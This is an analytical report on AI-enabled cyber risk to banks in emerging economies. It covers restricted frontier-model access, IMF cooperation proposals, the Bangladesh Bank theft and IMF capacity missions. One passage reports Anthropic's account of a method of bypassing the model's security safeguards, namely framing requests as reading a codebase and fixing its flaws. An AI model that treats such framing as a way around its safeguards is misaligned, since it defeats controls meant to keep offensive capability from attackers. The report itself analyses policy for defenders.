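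Such safeguards also make a model less useful to defenders. *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July, requests that triggered its security controls went to an older model, Opus 4.8. A bank that asked Fable 5 to prove that a flaw was exploitable could therefore have received an answer from Opus 4.8. That answer might still have been good enough. In June Anthropic was already selling Claude Security, a product that uses its public models to scan code and suggest patches.

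Defenders can also use open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose files the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November. AISI found that such models trail the strongest ones by some months, but a model that can find a vulnerability in a program can usually help the program's owner fix it. A bank that runs such a model on its own machines keeps its data and code in the country, which satisfies hosting rules, and no foreign government can switch the model off.

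An institution that runs an open-weight model itself has to provide the machines. A server that can run the largest models may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and staff must maintain and secure it. Renting one by the hour is far cheaper for an occasional scan, but if the nearest suitable data centre is abroad, the institution's code would again be hosted outside the country. A national payment company or a group of banks could share one server if they trust each other with their code.

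Language is a smaller obstacle, at least for code, because programmers everywhere use the same programming languages. But AI models tend to do worse in languages with little text online, so a tool that screens customers' messages for fraud may work less well in Twi or Amharic than in English.

A bank in Accra was therefore shut out in April from models that a bank in New York could use, but now faces a lag of some months and has to apply for access. The shortage of people who can check and fix what a model finds has not eased, and may have worsened, because anyone can now produce findings faster than a small team can deal with them.

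### Delay for attackers, delay for defenders

The argument for restriction is that it gives approved organisations time to fix software that the whole world uses while only they have the strongest model. A bank in Malawi that runs Linux and Microsoft products benefits from those repairs without paying anything or even knowing about the programme. In April, Deutsche Bank had more to gain from wider access than almost any bank in an EMDE. Its head, Christian Sewing, still told journalists that month that everyone was trying to get access but "it's right that access is limited for now", TechCentral reports.

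Only those who install the patches benefit, though. Attackers can use a patch to work out the flaw it fixes, so a large batch of patches can leave banks that are slow to install them worse off for a few weeks than if nobody had found the flaws. On balance the patches still help, provided that attackers would have found many of the same flaws within a year or so. This seems likely, because Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

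Bespoke software in EMDEs gets none of this help. Microsoft can examine Windows for every bank that uses it, but nobody in Project Glasswing has reason to examine a loan program written for a dozen banks in West Africa. By the time that program's vendor gets access to a comparable model, attackers may have one too. Anthropic accepts that its programme is far too small, and estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme had roughly 200 members in June, at most 0.2% of that number.

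It is also hard to restrict harmful uses without restricting helpful ones. Anthropic believed that the US order of 12 June responded to a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. By its account, the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which a bank's security team would also ask for. The government did not give details of its concern, so this is only Anthropic's account, but it shows why a vendor in Lagos could be mistaken for an attacker.

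Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, spoke at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok in October 2026, on a panel that included a deputy governor of Brazil's central bank. According to Bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026), he urged governments, technology companies and financial institutions to work together over the next 12 months to find and fix flaws while defenders still had some advantage. He said this advantage came partly from requiring users to pass identity checks before they can use certain capabilities. He also called for binding rules on AI, since voluntary measures by companies might not be enough.

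The newspaper's summary, in its own words, lists unequal access to defensive tools among the risks behind these proposals. Sellitto's argument makes that inequality more urgent, because if defenders have about a year, a vendor that waits eight months for approval has four left to scan, fix and distribute its code. A large American bank that began in April 2026 has had far longer. Faster approval for vendors in poorer countries would reduce the difference without opening the model to everyone, but someone would have to check the identity and security of small companies unknown to Anthropic. A central bank that supervises their customers could vouch for them.

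### Where to spend scarce computing power

Adrian and colleagues advise EMDEs with little computing power to use frontier AI first on vendors and service providers that support payment systems and other financial infrastructure. They reason that risk is often concentrated there, in custom software that takes a long time to patch.

A hypothetical country has 20 banks and $120,000 to spend on finding software flaws. Twelve of the banks use the same two-million-line main banking program, written by one vendor, and a payment company runs a one-million-line program that connects all 20. Dividing the money equally would give each bank $6,000. The 12 banks probably would not have the vendor's source code, and if they did, each would pay to find the same flaws.

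Following the IMF advice, the country scans the two shared programs instead. At the rates assumed earlier, their three million lines take $18,750 of computing and 660 days of an engineer's time. If engineers cost $25,000 a year, three of them can do the work in a year for $75,000. That leaves $26,250, or about $1,300 per bank, for routine scans of internet-facing servers.

| Use of the money | Cost | Share |
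|---|---|---|
| Computing to scan the two shared programs | $18,750 | 16% |
| Engineers to check and fix what the scans find | $75,000 | 62% |
| Routine server scans at all 20 banks | $26,250 | 22% |

In this example, the advice is a good guide to where to look, but computing is the smallest of the three costs. If the country spent the whole $120,000 on computing, it would find far more flaws but have nobody to fix them.

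The evidence for this advice from real attacks is more mixed. C-Edge in India is the kind of shared provider the IMF has in mind, but CloudSEK blamed the break-in on a badly configured server at another firm. Reading C-Edge's code would not have revealed that problem, though a cheap scan of the server could have. In Brazil, an employee of C&M sold his login, so the thieves needed no flaw in the code. Adrian and colleagues also recommend closer monitoring of transactions, which would have had a better chance of stopping the thieves.

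Infosys, a large vendor, has already tried something close to what the IMF suggests. In May it was using Claude Opus 4.7, a model without restricted access, to look for flaws in its banking software, Finacle, because it did not have Mythos (ThePrint). Financial firms around the world use Finacle, so a repair made in India can protect banks in other EMDEs too. Infosys has thousands of programmers and a reputation to protect. A vendor with ten employees and a dozen customers may lack the staff to fix 60 flaws and may not much want to learn about them, and only half of the supervisors in the IMF's 2023 survey had the legal power to inspect such a company. Where the supervisor lacks that power, banks could still insist on a scan and a repair deadline when they renew their contracts.

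## Why the IMF called for international cooperation

In their May 2026 post, IMF staff moved directly from the exposure of poorer countries to calling cooperation critical for global financial stability. This argument depends on harm crossing borders, just as the benefits do when Infosys repairs a flaw in India and banks in other countries become safer. If a weakness hurts only the country that has it, other countries have no financial stability reason to act, though they may want to help anyway.

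The step from exposure to cooperation needs four premises:

- Financial networks cross borders.
- Attackers choose weak points.
- Damage in one country spreads to others.
- A country pays only part of the cost of its own weakness, so it spends too little on removing it.

In the June Note, Adrian and colleagues write that no single jurisdiction can close the gap between technology and preparedness, and that regulators should coordinate so that "resilience does not depend on the weakest-link jurisdiction". They also cite research on why private spending on security may fall short of what society needs. That argument is usually about firms, but it extends to governments, because a finance minister in a poor country has little reason to spend scarce money on preventing losses in other countries.

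Suppose a security programme costs a country $10 million and prevents losses of $8 million at home and $6 million abroad. Paying for it alone would leave the country $2 million worse off, so the country may decide against it, even though the programme would prevent $14 million of losses in total. If foreign governments contribute $4 million, both sides gain $2 million. But if the programme prevents only $1 million of losses abroad, no contribution can leave both sides better off. The stability argument therefore depends on how much of the damage spreads across borders.

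### The weakest-link model

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the extreme case in 1983 with an island on which each citizen builds a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, however high the others have built. Hal Varian later applied the idea to computer security. If each country has a safety score s, the safety of the whole group is:

S = min(s₁, s₂, s₃)

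Suppose three countries have security scores of 8, 8 and 3, and each is only as safe as the weakest. All three then have a safety level of 3. Raising one of the 8s to 10 wouldn't change that, but raising the 3 to 5 would lift all three countries to 5. Even a rich country that cared only about itself would therefore spend its next dollar on the weakest country's security.

Real countries are not stretches of one wall, since a well-run bank in Singapore stays fairly safe when a bank elsewhere has poor defences. A more realistic version lets a share k of each country's safety depend on the weakest member and the rest on its own score:

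Sᵢ = (1 − k) × sᵢ + k × min(s₁, s₂, s₃)

The table gives the effect of raising the weakest score from 3 to 5.

| k | Strong country's safety before | After | Its gain | Weak country's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The weak country gains 2 points whatever k is, but the helper's gain shrinks as k falls. When k is 0.1, a point of improvement at home adds 0.9 to the strong country's safety and a point abroad adds 0.1. The strong country then gets more safety for its money by helping only if a point costs less than a ninth as much abroad as at home. That could be true of basic measures, because going from 3 to 5 may only require installing overdue patches, while going from 8 to 10 may require a new security centre.

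Countries might need an institution to organise the help. In the model, both strong countries gain if either one pays, so each has a reason to wait for the other.

The same reasoning can also favor excluding the weakest country over helping it. Removing the country with a score of 3 immediately raises the group's minimum to 8 and costs the remaining members much less than years of assistance. India's payments corporation did something similar in 2024, when it disconnected C-Edge for a day. Large international banks can permanently cut off banks in poor countries by closing the accounts they hold for them. Those countries then have trouble receiving remittances or paying for imports.

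### The Bangladesh Bank theft

The best-known attack through a weak point on a global network took place in February 2016. The network was Swift, a user-owned co-operative that carries payment instructions among more than 11,000 institutions but does not hold the money. Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, kept part of its foreign reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and used Swift to send instructions for that account.

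In 2018, US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the theft. They said the attackers had begun emailing the bank's staff about a year before the theft, posing as a job applicant. A Bangladeshi police investigator told Reuters that the bank had no firewall and used second-hand network switches that cost about $10 each. The attackers reached the computers connected to Swift and, on the night of Thursday 4 February, used the bank's credentials to send 35 payment orders to New York, totalling $951 million.

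The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. It held back the other 30 partly by luck, because the orders named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila and "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping company on a sanctions list. Bangladesh recovered one of the five payments, $20 million meant for a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, because a bank handling the transfer questioned the thieves' misspelling of "foundation". The remaining $81 million reached accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila.

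The thieves timed the theft around bank closures in three countries. Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh, the New York Fed was closed on Saturday and Sunday, and Monday was a holiday in Manila. The thieves had also disabled the printer that kept a paper record of Swift messages, so staff did not discover the orders until Saturday, when they could not reach anyone in New York. RCBC had the requests to stop the payments by Tuesday, but most of the money still left the accounts that day. Much of it went to casinos, which Philippine anti-money-laundering law did not then cover. Bangladesh recovered about $15 million later in the year.

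Swift responded with its Customer Security Programme. In 2017 it published security controls, 16 of them mandatory at first, and required every user to declare each year whether it complied. Users can ask to see each other's declarations, and Swift can report those that do not comply to their supervisors. Since 2021, someone independent of the team that runs the system has had to check the declaration. Thieves still sent false Swift orders from banks in Nepal, India and Chile in 2017 and 2018, but took far less than $81 million each time. The controls may partly explain the smaller losses, although banks everywhere had also become more alert.

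The theft fits the premises that networks cross borders and that attackers choose weak points, but it gives much less support to the premise that damage spreads. The New York Fed lost no money of its own, Swift's network kept running, and no bank in a rich country had to stop payments, so k was close to zero for the United States. Bangladesh was left about $66 million short, roughly a quarter of one per cent of its $28 billion reserves. RCBC bore the largest cost elsewhere, a fine of 1 billion pesos (about $21 million) from the Philippine central bank.

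The thieves who stole from Bangladesh's central bank needed both a weak network in Dhaka and weak casino rules in Manila. Better rules in the Philippines would have protected Bangladesh, so the country with the most to gain from helping the Philippines was another emerging economy.

A bulletin in 2015 telling central banks to check their Swift computers might also have helped, and it would have cost almost nothing. Thieves used false Swift orders to take about $12 million from Banco del Austro in Ecuador in January 2015, and tried the same at Tien Phong Bank in Vietnam late that year. Swift said it did not hear about the Ecuadorean theft until after the one in Bangladesh.

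### When help protects the helper

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 showed how a weak link in one country can cause damage in others. Russian military hackers, according to the US and British governments, hid malicious code in an update to an accounting program that a small Ukrainian company sold to local businesses. The code disrupted Ukrainian banks and cash machines, then spread through the internal networks of multinationals with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

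Unlike a theft from a single account, code that copies itself can do the same harm in every network it reaches. Maersk's other offices accepted network traffic from its Ukrainian office, so a flaw at a small vendor in Ukraine could stop work at ports in the United States and the Netherlands. Better security at that vendor would have been worth far more to foreigners than it would have cost.

A country that helps a weaker one defend against cyberattacks is most likely to protect itself when their systems have trusted connections, when both use the same vulnerable product, or when its companies own banks in the weaker country. South African groups own the largest banks in Lesotho, so South Africa has a direct interest in Lesotho's payment system that the United States lacks.

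If the harm would stay local, the case for helping must rest on development or fairness. An outage in Lesotho's payment system leaves people there unpaid, even though it has no measurable effect on New York. Donors have also encouraged poor countries to move wages and benefits to digital accounts, and the companies that built the AI models now used in attacks are mostly in the United States and China. These are serious reasons to help, but they lead to different choices than self-protection does. A donor that wants to protect its own banks would spend on widely connected providers in middle-income countries, while one concerned with hardship might choose a rural lender whose failure nobody abroad would notice. The second donor would also have to compare cybersecurity with vaccines and schools.

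The IMF's language of global stability fits the first kind of spending better. The word "disproportionately" in the May post fits either.

### What cooperation would consist of

**Sharing threat intelligence** means passing on details that help others detect an attack, such as the addresses it came from and the files it left behind. Banks do much of this through FS-ISAC, a US-based non-profit with member firms in more than 70 countries. Its fees depend on a firm's size, but a small bank also needs staff to read the alerts and act on them. National computer emergency teams exchange similar material, and any country with a team can usually take part.

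The United Nations is building a channel between governments. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), summarises a July 2026 meeting in New York chaired by El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López. Delegates spent most of the fourth day on capacity building and on a directory that lets one government find the right official in another during an attack. Poorer countries take part as full members. But the mechanism deals with international security in general, and the official listed in the directory may have no connection with the central bank.

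**Common incident reports** would help authorities recognise the same attack in different places. If three banks in three countries describe one attack as "ransomware", "an outage" and "a supplier problem", authorities comparing the reports may miss the link. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a standard set of fields for who is reporting, what happened, which services were affected and how the firm resolved the incident. A bank can fill in a few fields within hours and add the rest later, and computers can combine the reports.

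Adrian and colleagues want banks to report serious incidents promptly, name the functions and suppliers involved, and update the report as they recover. They also want countries to use similar definitions and thresholds. FIRE provides the form and the definitions, but each country decides which incidents a bank must report, how fast, and whether foreign authorities see the report.

The FSB's members come from 24 countries and territories and the European Union. The ten EMDEs among them, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, all have large economies, and none is a low-income country. Around 70 other jurisdictions, including Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, discuss the FSB's work in regional groups but do not make its decisions. Being outside the FSB matters less for FIRE than for most standards, since any authority can adopt the format for free. For the half of supervisors in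 the IMF's survey that had no dedicated reporting regime, copying it would be quicker than designing a form. In 2026 the FSB was also reviewing its members' cyber frameworks and updating its principles on cyber resilience, and countries outside it will have less influence over both.

**Coordinated disclosure** means that whoever finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a patch, often within an agreed 90 days, and the two then publish the details. Banks in rich and poor countries alike normally learn of the flaw only when the patch comes out. The exceptions favour the well connected, such as the members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic agreed to brief finance ministries and central banks after requests linked to the FSB, so countries with seats on the FSB were well placed to ask.

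**Joint exercises** let authorities learn whom to call before an attack happens. The G7 countries, none of which is an EMDE, rehearsed a large cross-border attack on finance in April 2024, and The Next Web reported in June 2026 that the European Central Bank was also running exercises. Even a small rehearsal between Bangladesh Bank and the New York Fed might have revealed, before the theft from Bangladesh Bank's account, that nobody answered the phone at weekends. The New York Fed set up a 24-hour hotline for its account holders after the theft.

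**Aligned oversight of global providers** would give cloud and AI companies one consistent set of requirements. The EU has gone furthest. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025, and that November its authorities named 19 technology companies, including the largest cloud providers, for direct supervision. A small African central bank has no comparable power over Amazon or Microsoft, because they could easily do without its country's market. But the bank still benefits if a company that strengthens its systems for European supervisors uses the same systems everywhere.

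Swift's oversight is a more inclusive precedent. The central banks of the Group of Ten, which are rich countries, oversee Swift under Belgium's lead. A wider forum also includes authorities from countries such as India, China and South Africa, but not Bangladesh.

The countries with the least capacity can thus receive most of what cooperation produces but have little part in designing it. Being involved would be most useful for rules whose details determine whether a small authority can comply, such as reporting deadlines.

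### From June to the Bangkok meetings

Georgieva made her clearest case for cooperation in Brussels in June. Digital Watch's *IMF chief calls for stronger cooperation on AI-related cybersecurity risks* reports that she appealed to advanced and developing economies to work together. But she said there is no world cybersecurity organisation and that "in the current geopolitical environment it's ...", according to The Next Web.

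By late August her emphasis had shifted. Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026) describes a Washington briefing where she warned that poorer countries could miss the gains from AI. In its account, she mentioned possible risks to financial stability but did not call for cooperation on cybersecurity.

In an October article published during the annual meetings in Bangkok, Georgieva wrote that regulators had stepped up international coordination and that this "should continue". She wanted countries to test their banks' resilience and set priorities according to their cyber maturity, and offered the IMF's help with building capacity. Her request was milder than the one in May, when her staff called stronger coordination critical.

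In their article on the October stability report, published the same week, Vamvakidis and Wu ask for better incident reporting and more resilience testing. They advise emerging and developing economies to rebuild buffers, but do not repeat the claim that these economies are more exposed to cyberattacks. Leaving the claim out does not retract it, but IMF staff no longer included it among the points they put first.

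According to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026), Georgieva's speech to the full meeting was mainly about debt, energy and uneven growth. In her closing remarks on 17 October, she said members broadly agreed that AI needed guardrails and that governments, companies and international institutions should cooperate more. TMTPost's *国际货币基金组织总裁：秋季年会达成三项核心共识* (2026), a Chinese report on those remarks, adds that ten partners had promised the IMF more than $100 million for capacity development in general.

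The IMF's steering committee of ministers, the International Monetary and Financial Committee, also issued a statement through its chair, the Saudi finance minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan. The United States had pressed for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, but the final text used "advanced intelligence technologies" and never mentioned artificial intelligence. The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks* (2026) quotes a warning that these technologies could amplify financial vulnerabilities. It lists promises of support for countries with short-term financing problems but reports no commitment on cybersecurity.

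The most concrete product was *The Bangkok Blueprint for Fraud-Resilient Financial Services* (World Bank, 2026), which the Bank of Thailand, the IMF and the World Bank launched on 14 October. It presents 12 considerations for dealing with cyber-enabled fraud, such as online scams. EconoTimes' *Bank of Thailand, IMF and World Bank Group Launch Fraud-Resilient Finance Blueprint* (2026) lists cross-border cooperation among the blueprint's five pillars. The intended users include policymakers, regulators and financial institutions, according to AsiaOne's *IMF, World Bank launch 'Bangkok Blueprint' to fight cyber fraud* (2026).

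Scams are a large problem in Southeast Asia. bangkokbiznews' *เหตุฉ้อโกงชนวนวิกฤติระดับมหภาค ไทยชู “Bangkok Blueprint” สู่ความร่วมมือโลก* (2026) reports that speakers in Bangkok warned that scams could threaten economic stability and poor people's access to finance. But most scammers persuade customers to send money, whereas the attackers in the May warning break into the bank or its suppliers. The two overlap when a deceptive email gives an intruder a password. A faster way to trace and freeze stolen money across borders would help against both, and might have saved Bangladesh most of the $81 million stolen in 2016, but it would not patch a server or restore a payment system.

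*IMF/World Bank meetings leave developing countries with more questions than answers* (2026), a Reuters report in Gulf Times, says the IMF and World Bank meetings ended with no new initiatives for the developing world, which is a little harsh given the Blueprint. It quotes Mauricio Cárdenas, a former finance minister of Colombia, as saying the two institutions bring in AI experts but offer no "specific, concrete advice" on how to prepare.

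### Distrust, leaks and the cost of rules

Rival governments have good reasons not to share what they know about attacks, because some of them carry out the attacks and a warning can reveal how the sender found out. In Bangkok, nearly half the delegates at the steering committee walked out when Russia's finance minister spoke, Gulf Times reports. *IMFC chair says global economy resilient; delegates walk out on Russian official* (Shalal, Lawder and Strupczewski, 2026) attributes the walkout to divisions over the war in Ukraine. Six months earlier, the committee had failed to agree a joint statement for the eighth time. *IMFC Chair's Summary Analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (Bretton Woods Project, 2026) attributes that failure to rivalry between major shareholders. Governments can also use shared networks to put pressure on rivals, as the EU did in 2022 when it had Russia's largest banks cut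 off from Swift.

But much useful cooperation doesn't require rivals to trust each other. Ghana's central bank can exchange warnings with its counterparts in Nigeria and Britain whether or not Russia approves. Even at the UN, where rivals meet, delegates adopted the July agenda without objection, UNIDIR notes. All 191 IMF members also accepted the wording of the October statement, according to The Straits Times. Sharing intelligence would require much more trust than agreeing on an agenda or a cautious sentence, but setting up a directory of telephone numbers would require only a little more.

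Leaks are a harder problem, because every extra person who knows about an unpatched flaw could reveal it. If each of n recipients has a chance q of leaking, and they act independently, then:

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each organisation told about a software flaw had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, a figure invented for illustration, telling 12 organisations would give a 6% chance of a leak, while telling one authority in each of the IMF's 191 member countries would give a 62% chance. Microsoft gives selected security companies advance details of flaws in its products, and in 2012 it expelled a Chinese company for leaking some of those details. In 2025 it stopped sending working attack code to firms in countries, including China, whose laws require them to report flaws to the government.

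Including every poor country in early disclosure could therefore do the most harm to those slowest to patch. It would be safer to tell them what to do without explaining why. An authority can ask banks to take a certain type of server offline until Thursday, or to keep staff on duty for an urgent update, which reveals much less than describing the flaw would. Attackers may still guess something from the instruction, so it should go out shortly before the patch. Once the patch is public, quick, wide distribution matters much more than secrecy.

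Common rules also cost small banks more relative to their size. If compliance costs $200,000 a year, that is 0.01% of assets for a bank with $2 billion and 4% for a rural lender with $5 million, probably more than the lender earns. The lender might close or give up digital services, leaving its customers with only cash. Adrian and colleagues accept the point and recommend "scalable and proportionate frameworks" for EMDEs.

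Proportionate rules seem to conflict with the weakest-link argument, since they hold small institutions to a lower standard. The conflict is smaller if supervisors base the rules on an institution's connections rather than its size. C&M Software was small but needed strict rules because it had access to the settlement accounts of many Brazilian institutions. A village lender that can send only its own money through a larger bank can do little harm to others, so basic patching, a second approver for large payments and a cap on transfers could be enough.

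Caps and separation also reduce k. Brazil's R$15,000 limit made every institution behind a provider less dependent on that provider's security, without requiring the provider to become safer first. A country can set such a limit alone and fairly cheaply while it waits for help or an international agreement. The limit does not help a weak institution's customers if the institution's own systems fail, and they would still need the kind of support the IMF asked for.

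## What capacity support consists of and how far it reaches

The IMF's help with cybersecurity begins with a formal request from a central bank or supervisor. IMF staff discuss the authority's rules and needs, agree with it on what to work on, visit the country, and write a report with recommendations. Gaidosch and colleagues explain that a visit can include reviewing regulations or writing a manual for bank examiners. Staff may also help with inspections at commercial banks or run a crisis exercise. A single visit typically begins several years of work.

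### A week in Tbilisi

Such reports stay confidential unless the authority agrees to publish them. Georgia's central bank, which also supervises the country's banks, agreed to publish the IMF's report on its visit of 24 to 28 June 2024. That report shows what support a country receives.

Much of the capacity support is diagnosis. In Georgia, for example, three large banks hold most of the financial sector's assets, and the central bank had four people to supervise cyber risk. The unit's head was personally responsible for all three banks, and about 30% of the unit's time went on reviewing new bank products. One inspection was due that year, and the staff had no manual. All four went on each inspection, typically for a week, and then checked the quality of their own report.

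The visitors also compared Georgia's cyber rules, topic by topic, with a model regulation. The rules lacked clear duties for a bank's board, for example, and did not mention a list of outside providers. The three large banks answered to a second agency, which followed a different international standard and had its own audit requirements. That agency sent threat warnings to the large banks but not to the small ones. The large banks shared information with each other but were reluctant to include the small ones, citing the cost and how little they would get back.

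The report makes 17 recommendations, eight for the next 12 months and nine for the year after that. It advises the central bank to add two or three generalist supervisors to the unit, write a manual, and replace its separate rules on IT and cyber risk with a single regulation. Banks would have six months after the regulation came out to work out where they fell short, and the three largest would have to comply first.

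Training took place online in 2023 and used case studies. The visitors of 2024 then gave a presentation on testing and crisis exercises, but other organisations had run the exercises that Georgia's banks had already completed. The US aid agency USAID had organised one recently, and the World Bank another about five years before. The United States closed USAID in July 2025, so the next exercise may need a different sponsor.

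The visit also followed up on an earlier IMF review, which had made five main recommendations on cyber risk. By 2024 Georgia had acted on four of them, one only in part. It had amended its information security law, introduced incident reports, and issued guidance on cloud services and on audits. The fifth recommendation, a framework for testing, was one reason for the 2024 request. Georgia's response is encouraging, although the central bank already had its own plan to move closer to international standards.

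The report came out in December 2024, six months after the visit to Tbilisi, and its last deadlines therefore fall in about December 2026. The visit took place before Claude Mythos Preview existed.

TechNewsTT's *IMF report urges stronger Central Bank cybersecurity response* (2023) describes a similar five-day visit to Trinidad and Tobago in 2022, during which IMF staff also assessed the central bank's own security. Georgia's report does not cover central bank security, but the attacks on the central banks of Lesotho and Bangladesh show why capacity support should include it. *Cybersecurity Regulation, Supervision, and Resilience* (Gaidosch and Caron, 2020) contains similar advice for Belize, written by an IMF staff member and an outside expert.

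### The toolkit, the courses and the reviews

The model regulation used in Georgia is part of an eight-element toolkit that also includes a tool for checking a bank against the regulation, a guide for examiners, and a list of documents to request before an inspection. The toolkit means an authority with two specialists doesn't have to write everything from scratch. But the authority could still end up with a good regulation that its staff have no time to enforce, which is already a common problem in EMDEs.

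Courses can reach many more people than visits can. The IMF holds an annual cybersecurity workshop (its survey went to the countries invited) and offers an online course on cyber supervision. The IMF's *Cyber Risk Supervision (CRS)* announces a one-week in-person course in Mumbai in February 2026, and the Joint Vienna Institute's *Cyber Risk Regulation and Supervision* describes similar training in Austria. Both are for supervisors who are not cyber specialists but have at least a year's experience supervising financial institutions. In a week, supervisors can learn what to ask a bank about its backups, but probably not how to judge a technical answer.

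Financial Sector Assessment Program reviews provide the fullest diagnosis. Countries whose financial sectors the IMF considers systemically important must take part, and the IMF expects to review them every five years. Participation is voluntary for all others, which is one reason the in-depth cyber reviews have covered mostly advanced economies and a few large EMDEs. Gaidosch and colleagues draw many of their good practices from these reviews, and concede that applying them in the wider group of EMDEs can be difficult because data and institutions there differ so much.

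### What the IMF teaches

*Good Practices in Cyber Risk Regulation and Supervision*, the IMF paper of January 2026, brings together what its staff have learned from this work since 2017. Gaidosch and colleagues do not present it as a binding standard. Its advice to authorities has five pillars:

- Rules should cover technology and cyber risk together. A bank needs working backups whether a disk fails or an attacker encrypts it, so separate rules tend to overlap or conflict, as they did in Georgia.
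- Someone must be responsible. A bank's board should decide how much risk it accepts, and the bank should have a cybersecurity budget separate from its general IT budget.
- Banks should test their defences regularly and keep control of outside providers. Their contracts should give the supervisor the right to audit the provider.
- Supervisors should monitor banks from a distance, inspect them on site, compare several banks on one issue and run exercises.
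- The country needs a plan for the whole sector, which includes incident reports, a map of shared providers and analysis of what a severe attack would do to financial stability.

Some of the more practical advice is to do less, which saves significant work for an authority with four specialists. Supervisors should not collect information they cannot evaluate. They should also leave the technical details of a bank's weaknesses with the bank, because storing such details for every bank makes a supervisor a more attractive target. A map of shared providers is useful even if it includes only the most important connections.

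Rules also have to fit small banks. Under the IMF's approach, most controls apply to every bank, but a small bank can carry them out more simply.

| Requirement | Large bank | Small bank |
|---|---|---|
| Control who can use which system | Dedicated, automated system | Manual process or standard Windows tools |
| Test whether intruders can get in | At least yearly, by an independent, globally recognised firm | Possibly less often |
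| Put someone in charge of security | Senior executive independent of the IT department | Some overlap with IT where specialists are scarce |
| Have cyber knowledge on the board | Enough across the board to question management | One informed member, or an expert the board can consult |

A bank with 30 employees must still have access control, but it does not have to buy the software that a bank with 30,000 employees needs.

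This flexibility is somewhat at odds with the shortage of specialists. Gaidosch and colleagues generally prefer rules that state a result and let the bank choose how to achieve it, because detailed rules go out of date faster. But they accept that more detailed rules can suit less developed financial systems. A generalist can check whether a bank met a rule to patch internet-facing servers within seven days, but it takes an expert to judge whether it patched them "in proportion to the risk". A country with few experts might do better to start with ten precise requirements and replace them as its staff gain experience, even if some soon become outdated.

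### When the patch comes late

In their June Note, Adrian and colleagues add advice specifically for EMDEs. The advice starts with the skills to assess outside providers, because these countries rely on them more. An examiner with those skills could ask a payment company which of its staff can send orders in a client's name, and whether one stolen login would be enough. Authorities also need reliable intelligence on threats, and data on how finance depends on other sectors and other countries. For example, two banks may use different payment providers that both rent space in the same data centre abroad. The second provider is then a poor backup, and the supervisor can learn about the shared data centre only by asking.

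The Note also covers bespoke software that takes a long time to patch. Adrian and colleagues want vendors to write safer code and produce patches faster. In the meantime, they recommend that banks monitor transactions more closely and use compensating controls, which limit the harm an attacker can do while the flaw remains.

Suppose a bank has to wait 60 days for a patch, each day brings a 0.1% chance that thieves break in, and they could steal $5 million. If L is the amount they could take, then:

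Expected loss = [1 − (1 − 0.001)⁶⁰] × L

With a 60-day wait for the patch and no other protection, the expected loss is about $290,000. Getting the patch in 30 days would roughly halve it, to $148,000. If monitoring instead stopped the thieves after they had taken $200,000, the expected loss would fall to about $12,000, even with the 60-day wait. These figures are invented, but the advantage of such controls is plausible because a bank can often introduce a limit or a second approval itself but has little power to hurry its vendor. The controls would sometimes delay legitimate payments, and they wouldn't protect against ransomware, for which the bank needs backups.

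The IMF can teach a supervisor to require these controls, but it doesn't install them or repair the vendor's code. Starting with supervisors makes sense because a trained examiner can influence every bank in the country, but ordering a bank to fix a server achieves little if nobody there is able to fix it.

### How many countries it reaches

Demand has grown quickly. Ravikumar counts about 50 bilateral engagements on cybersecurity between 2021 and 2023. Gaidosch and colleagues count 108 missions to EMDEs over four years. The two totals overlap and probably use different definitions, so adding them would be a mistake. The IMF's mission records give these yearly figures:

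| Region | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 14 | 18 |
| Asia and Pacific | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Europe | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Middle East and Central Asia | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Western Hemisphere | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| IMF headquarters | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 21 | 31 | 34 |

More than half of the missions in 2024 were in Africa, where preparedness was among the lowest in the IMF's survey, so the help seems to go where it is needed.

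Capacity support is still limited. If every mission in 2024 had been like the one to Georgia, with three people for five days, the year's 34 missions would have amounted to 510 person-days in the field. That is less than six days for each of the 90 countries the IMF invited to its survey, not counting preparation and reports. In 2023, 40 of the 74 authorities that answered the survey had no specialised cyber unit. If each of the 40 needed four missions, for rules, training, inspections and an exercise, the IMF would need almost five years at the 2024 rate and could help nobody else during that time.

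### Who pays, and what changed after May

Governments and other partners pay for roughly half of the IMF's capacity development, and the IMF covers the rest. The mission counts don't include costs, so it is hard to judge what share goes to cybersecurity. Assuming $150,000 per mission for salaries and travel, 34 missions would cost about $5 million a year, a modest sum for a group of donors.

Experienced staff may be scarcer than money. Ravikumar ran the survey and co-wrote the Georgia report and both of the 2026 texts on AI. Ravikumar also led the opening session of an online regional workshop that CEMLA, an association of Latin American central banks, held in October 2025 with the IMF's technical support (CEMLA, 2025). Gaidosch's name appears nearly as often. Even with a larger budget, the IMF could not quickly add people who know both bank supervision and computer security, and it has to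 compete for them with banks and technology companies.

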